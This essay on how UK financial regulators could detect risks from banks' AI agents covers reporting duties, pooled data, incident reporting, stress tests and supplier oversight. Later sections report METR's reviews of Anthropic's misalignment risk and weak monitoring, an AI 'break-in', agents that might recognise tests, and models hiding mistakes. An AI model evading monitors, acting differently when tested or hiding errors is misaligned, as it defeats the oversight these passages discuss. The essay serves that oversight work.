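A regulator can keep neutral rules on how firms must treat customers and add narrower rules on what they must report about AI. The American surveillance law is a precedent. In 2001 Congress replaced "numbers dialed" with neutral wording that covered the internet. In the same section, it required investigators to file a sealed report with a court whenever they installed their own device to monitor internet traffic. The public had been worried about an FBI tool called Carnivore, and the reporting duty covered tools of that type without naming Carnivore.

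A year later Congress passed another reporting law that did name the tool, by its new title, DCS-1000. Ohm thinks this was a mistake, and suggests describing a technology one or two steps more generally than the product that caused the concern. In a rule about AI agents, "GPT-6.2 Astra" would be too specific, because the name may mean little in a year, and "software" would be too broad, because it would cover even spreadsheets. "An AI system that can move customers' money without approval for each payment" is about right. The rule would also need the periodic review that Koops recommends, in case agents start doing something equally risky that involves no payments.

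Such a duty would work best if firms had to report that they were using an agent, as well as any serious harm it caused. If they only had to report serious harm, the FCA would not learn about the savings tool in the invented example, since no single driver lost very much. If the FCA knew which banks had such tools, it could ask them how many of their customers' payments bounced before and after the launch. The existing Consumer Duty would give it grounds to act on the answer.

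## What would let a technology-neutral regulator see new risks earlier?

If the FCA had a list of which banks use which AI agents, it would know whom to ask about bounced payments, but it would still have to wait for the answers and compare them. Several proposals would shorten that wait or let the FCA discover problems before they cause harm, and some came into use during 2026.

### Comparing many firms at once

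Mills recommends that the FCA build an "agentic supervisory model". The FCA's own AI agents would sort firms' submissions, draft requests for information, and track complaints, prices and customer outcomes across firms in nearly real time. The agents could prepare actions but would need a supervisor's approval to take them.

The main argument for this is that when a supplier updates a shared model, each bank that uses it may notice only a slight change, too small to investigate. Suppose 200 banks each get about 100 complaints a month, and an update raises complaints by 10 per cent at the 40 banks that use the model. A monthly count typically varies by about its square root by chance alone, which here is about 10 complaints, the same size as the increase at each affected bank.

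| What the supervisor counts | Usual complaints | After the update | Typical chance variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One affected bank | 100 | 110 | 10 |
| All 200 banks | 20,000 | 20,400 | 141 |
| The 40 banks that use the model | 4,000 | 4,400 | 63 |

At one bank, the rise looks like normal monthly variation. Across all 200, it is nearly three times the usual variation, which might prompt a question. Among the 40 that share a model, it is more than six times, which is hard to dismiss. Pooling the data therefore helps the FCA recognise a pattern sooner, and it works much better if the FCA knows which firms share a model. Pooling also depends on recent data, but firms now send complaint data only twice a year. Mills accepts that continuous reporting would be a burden, and that small firms may need simpler systems and more time.

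Regulators are already building AI tools for supervision. In June 2026 the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, said the agency was exploring AI agents as a "first responder" in monitoring wholesale markets, where it handles a billion rows of data a day (PYMNTS's *Watchdogs Build Their Own Agents to Keep Up*, 2026). By October Rathi was also considering agents that review cases and find gaps in intelligence (EconoTimes' *U.K. Watchdog Weighs AI Assistance for Regulatory Case Reviews*, 2026). The CFTC's chairman says the agency is building AI to police markets (Law360's *CFTC's Selig Says Agency Is Building AI To Police Markets*). In December, Davis's *Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision* (2026) described agencies using AI to monitor firms' exposures and communications.

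None of this yet shows that AI finds new kinds of risk sooner. The best precedent is the CFTC's spoofing software, which helped catch other traders after Sarao had explained what to look for. Software is good at finding more examples of a known pattern, but searching for anything unusual is harder because something unusual is always happening among 50,000 firms.

Suppose an automated check looks at all 50,000 firms once a month, catches 95 per cent of those with a fault and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. If 50 firms have the fault, the check flags about 48 of them, along with about 500 firms without it. At half a day per alarm, investigating them would occupy about thirteen people full-time. Running the check daily would catch faults sooner, but at the same error rate it would produce about 500 false alarms a day. The FCA could require stronger evidence before raising an alarm, but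 that would bring back some of the delay in detecting faults.

### Reading the agents' logs

Complaints and prices reveal only harms that somebody has felt or measured. If a supervisor had continuous access to agents' logs, it could look for other harms, and it would not have to wait the weeks that a firm may take to hand over records.

A supervisor with access to logs would still not know what to look for, and even Anthropic took months to find Claude's January break-in in its own logs. Access would therefore probably help most after a first suspicion, by shortening the time it takes to confirm a pattern.

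Copying agents' logs would greatly reduce privacy, because they can be full of sensitive details. A regulator that copied every bank's logs would hold a more revealing collection than any single bank, and that collection would be an obvious target for hackers.

The FCA could instead leave the logs where they are and ask every bank the same question, such as how many of the agent's transfers led to a bounced payment within a week. The banks would return only counts, so the FCA would collect much less personal data, and the process should be nearly as fast. But a bank could run the search badly, or its agent could have written a misleading log, so supervisors would have to check a sample of the answers against customers' accounts.

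Banks would also need to define AI uses in the same way. The Bank of England reports that a member of the AI Consortium, which it runs with the FCA, complained at the June 2026 meeting that firms' definitions are inconsistent. If one bank calls its savings tool an agent and another calls a similar tool a workflow, a regulator can't compare their totals.

### Incidents and near misses

Financial firms already have to report serious incidents quickly. In the UK, a firm must tell the FCA immediately about anything that could affect its services and cause serious detriment to a customer. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, sets deadlines for reporting major computer incidents. A firm must send a first notice within four hours of classifying the incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. It must send a fuller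 report within 72 hours of the first notice, and a final report within a month after that.

These deadlines are far shorter than the 15 days in the EU's AI Act, but they start only when someone at the firm notices the incident. If a bank takes seven months to notice, a four-hour deadline makes hardly any difference. DORA also focuses on the security of computer systems and data, so bad estimates from a savings agent with no technical faults may not count as an incident.

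DORA's rule on recurring incidents would suit AI agents well. It counts minor incidents together as one major incident if they happened at least twice in six months, appear to have the same root cause and jointly meet the threshold. Firms have to check for this every month. The rule applies within a single firm, so it would miss a fault that occurred once at each of 200 banks, but a regulator could apply the same test to reports from all of them.

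Near misses could provide an even earlier warning. In autumn 1974 a United Airlines crew misunderstood an approach procedure near Washington and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The United States then set up a confidential reporting system for aviation in 1976. NASA runs it because NASA can't punish pilots. A pilot who reports an unintentional breach within ten days can usually avoid a penalty.

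In the earlier example of 200 firms, the regulator recognised the pattern only after about 250 harmful occurrences. If there were ten near misses for each harmful occurrence, and people reported both at the same rate, the regulator would still need about 250 events, but only about 23 of them would have hurt anyone.

Seeing new risks earlier depends on firms noticing near misses, including unusual payments that their own controls quietly reject. A rule could require firms to count blocked actions and explain any sudden rise. Reporting would also have to be fairly safe for firms, since Reed and colleagues warn that firms may prefer not to know about their agents' failures. The FCA would lose some fines by protecting firms that report early, and it could not extend that protection to firms that had ignored the problem for months.

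Members of the consortium suggested standard reports for AI incidents, so that firms could learn from one another's failures. One of its working groups proposed four steps for handling incidents: identify the type of failure, find the signals that reveal it, decide the minimum evidence needed to diagnose it, and contain it with prepared controls. The third step would help most with the FCA's difficulty in tracing causes, because firms would know in advance what evidence to save. Mills adds that the authorities should agree in advance who does what when one AI failure hits many firms, and rehearse their response.

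### Testing with real customers

The FCA's AI Live Testing scheme aims to ensure that AI tools are being monitored when they first fail. Suppose a bank tries its savings tool on 2,000 customers, 200 of whom have irregular wages, and the tool causes a bounced payment for ten of those 200. If the FCA relied only on customers' reports, and 2 per cent of cases led to one, it would have an 18 per cent chance of hearing about even a single case. Checking every customer's account during the trial would reveal all ten.

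The advantage of a trial comes from checking every customer in it, so a trial that waited for complaints would add little. The bank would also have to compare customers with different kinds of income, since ten bounced payments among 2,000 people might not stand out in the overall total. Even a well-run trial would miss a harm that takes ten years to appear or depends on what other banks' agents do. Its results may also stop applying when the supplier updates the model.

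Mills wants the FCA's AI Lab, which houses its testing schemes, to also assess models itself. The FCA could then learn about a model's weaknesses before banks build on it, without relying on the supplier's account. Mills does not want the lab to certify models. That seems wise, because a bank could cite a certificate in its defence when something went wrong, and the FCA might be slower to recognise a fault in a model it had approved.

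### Stress tests that include the agents

A live test shows how one firm's agent treats its customers. A regulator could use a stress test to see how agents from many firms affect one another before those effects first occur in practice.

The Bank of England has already run a similar exercise with people. In its system-wide exploratory scenario, about 50 banks, insurers, funds and other firms described how they would respond to the same market shock. Each firm's plan looked reasonable by itself, but when the Bank compared them, it found that some firms were counting on loans that banks did not intend to make.

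To test AI agents, each firm could run its own in a copy of its systems instead of asking managers what they would do. The Bank would describe a shock, such as a widely used model misreading a credit rating. It would add up the agents' sales, work out how far prices would fall, and send the new prices back for another round. If the agents kept selling, the Bank would have found herding that no single firm's records could show. *Project Logos* studies similar behaviour with artificial portfolio managers, while this test would use the firms' own agents.

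The test could fail if the agents recognise it as a test, or if the Bank chooses the wrong shock, as Northern Rock did in its own stress tests. The results would also go out of date quickly. The exercise with people ran from June 2023 to November 2024, long enough that most firms would now replace their models at least once. So a small test every few months would be more useful than a thorough one every two years.

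Consortium members preferred wargaming, in which people and systems act out a crisis to find out what breaks, to forecasting exactly what would happen. According to the Bank of England, they also distinguished two kinds of contagion. One follows a supplier's outage and spreads within minutes. The other comes from shared errors that build up gradually and may become apparent only when someone compares firms. Wargaming suits the fast kind, for which detection would come too late and firms need automatic limits. The pooled complaint figures work better for the slow kind.

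### Overseeing the suppliers

If 40 banks have the same fault because they bought the same model, the company that made it should be the quickest source of information. The Critical Third Parties regime gives UK regulators access to some suppliers. Its rules came into force in January 2025 but applied to no company until 13 July 2026, when the Treasury's designation of the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle took effect, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026).

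On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 to its list of critical third parties (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). BlackRock is listed partly as a technology company, because other institutions use its Aladdin investment software. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among the nine companies on the list. The Treasury can designate more companies at any time but expects the number to stay small.

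Designated suppliers must manage risks to their critical services and communicate promptly with regulators and customers during major incidents. That should help regulators detect outages sooner. They could learn from a single Microsoft report what would otherwise reach them in hundreds of separate reports from banks.

The FCA says oversight of designated firms is limited to the resilience of their services, which mostly means whether they keep working. Google makes the Gemini models behind Starling's assistant, and its cloud business is now designated. If Gemini misjudged irregular wages at every bank that used it but stayed online all year, Google could meet its resilience duties and the regulators might not hear about the errors. Designating OpenAI would leave the same gap. The FCA's powers under the regime currently cover only systemic problems, and Mills suggests asking the government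 to strengthen them.

Regulators also need to know which companies firms' suppliers depend on. *Frontier and agentic AI* (2026), a paper from Dubai's financial regulator, the DFSA, warns that firms with different direct suppliers may all depend on the same underlying model or infrastructure. For example, three banks could buy savings tools from three small companies that all use the same OpenAI model. UK firms will have to report more about their suppliers from 2027, according to Linklaters (2026). This should help if the reports cover companies far enough down the supply chain.

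The largest suppliers operate worldwide, so one country's regulators see only part of their business. The EU designated 19 technology companies under its own regime in November 2025, and UK regulators signed an agreement with their EU counterparts in January 2026 to cooperate on oversight (Insurance Journal's *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU* (2026)). EU regulators could then warn UK regulators about a fault that appeared first in the EU.

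International bodies could help by agreeing on what to measure. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation among the largest economies, published possible indicators for monitoring AI in October 2025 and urged authorities to align their definitions. In August 2026, *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets* (Randall, 2026) described warnings about AI and financial stability from the FSB and two other bodies. The dangers included stretched share prices, borrowing by small investors and cyber attacks. Supervisors already have figures for most of these, so the FSB's indicators may do more than the warnings to help detect new risks. The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), which does similar work for market regulators, surveyed AI's uses and risks in a March 2025 report and left open whether to follow it with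 recommendations. Neither body can compel countries to collect data.

### Assessors inside AI developers

Some of the information a supervisor would want about a model exists only inside the company that develops it. During 2026 outside assessors gained much more access to such companies, but they were looking for catastrophic risks, such as a model that works against its developer.

METR, one of these assessors, began with a pilot in February and March with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, examining the risks from AI agents that the companies used internally (METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026)). METR also reviewed part of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in February. It found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion and expected Anthropic to revise the public version (METR, 2026).

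In its second risk report, published in August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk, the risk that models pursue aims their developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed a gap in its filters against chemical and biological misuse that it had missed for eleven months, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the report.

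METR's review of the misalignment section followed on 20 October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July. They attributed this mainly to the models not yet being capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and less to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

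The internal version of the report contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This was the clearest benefit of access, since an outsider with only the published report would have reached the same rating but with too much confidence in the monitoring. Even with access, nobody could say how much the monitoring had missed, which was the main uncertainty.

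A second review, on 5 November, drew on extensive non-public data as well as the report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk from automating AI research, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A threshold gives poor warning if informed people can't agree on whether it has been crossed, and a bank's limit on "unusual" agent behaviour could have the same problem.

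The terms of access have since improved. In October, Anthropic announced that it would give six METR staff access much like an employee's. It said it could require narrow redactions but could not veto their reports. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These groups can publish independently within an agreed scope, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

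Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared the idea to supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison, arguing that METR has too few staff, that its people have close social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants. The last objection is the most serious, because METR is inside Anthropic by invitation and a bank can't ask the FCA to leave. But Gyges wrote before the assessors publicly criticised Anthropic's evidence in the October and November reviews, so they have been a useful source of information even without the power to order changes. American bank examiners had that power before 2008, and many of them worked inside the banks that failed.

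For a financial regulator, the larger limitation is what the assessments cover. An assessor looking for signs of sabotage has no reason to check how a model treats people with irregular wages. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, has a similar focus. By December 2025 it had tested more than 30 advanced models, mainly for dangerous abilities such as hacking and for weak safeguards. The UK has no AI law that requires developers to cooperate with it. Mills recommends closer ties between the institute and the FCA. These would help the FCA learn, with little effort, of a model's general faults, such as a tendency to hide mistakes. The FCA could then ask banks whether their agents had the same fault.

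### Scarce experts and shared blind spots

Nearly all these proposals need people who understand both AI and finance. Banks, AI companies and regulators compete for them, and consortium members worried that the shortage could become a risk to the system. The FCA's workload is also growing. PYMNTS reported that it is preparing to supervise the anti-money-laundering controls of about 60,000 more businesses, including law and accountancy firms. Six assessors inside one AI developer is a small team, but the FCA could not spare six experts for each of its large firms and suppliers.

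AI tools would ease the shortage, but they could miss the same harmful decisions as the models they check. Suppose a bank's checking model and the FCA's each miss 10 per cent of harmful decisions. If their mistakes are independent, 1 per cent get past both (0.1 × 0.1). If both are built on the same underlying model and miss the same cases, 10 per cent get past both, and the FCA's check adds confidence without catching anything more. Buying from a different supplier may not solve this, since Ross and colleagues found that capable models from different companies also behaved alike.

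The FCA could plant known faults in test data and measure how often the models miss the same ones. It could also keep some checks that don't use AI, such as a count of bounced payments, which doesn't depend on any model's assessment of the agent, whether at the bank or at the FCA.
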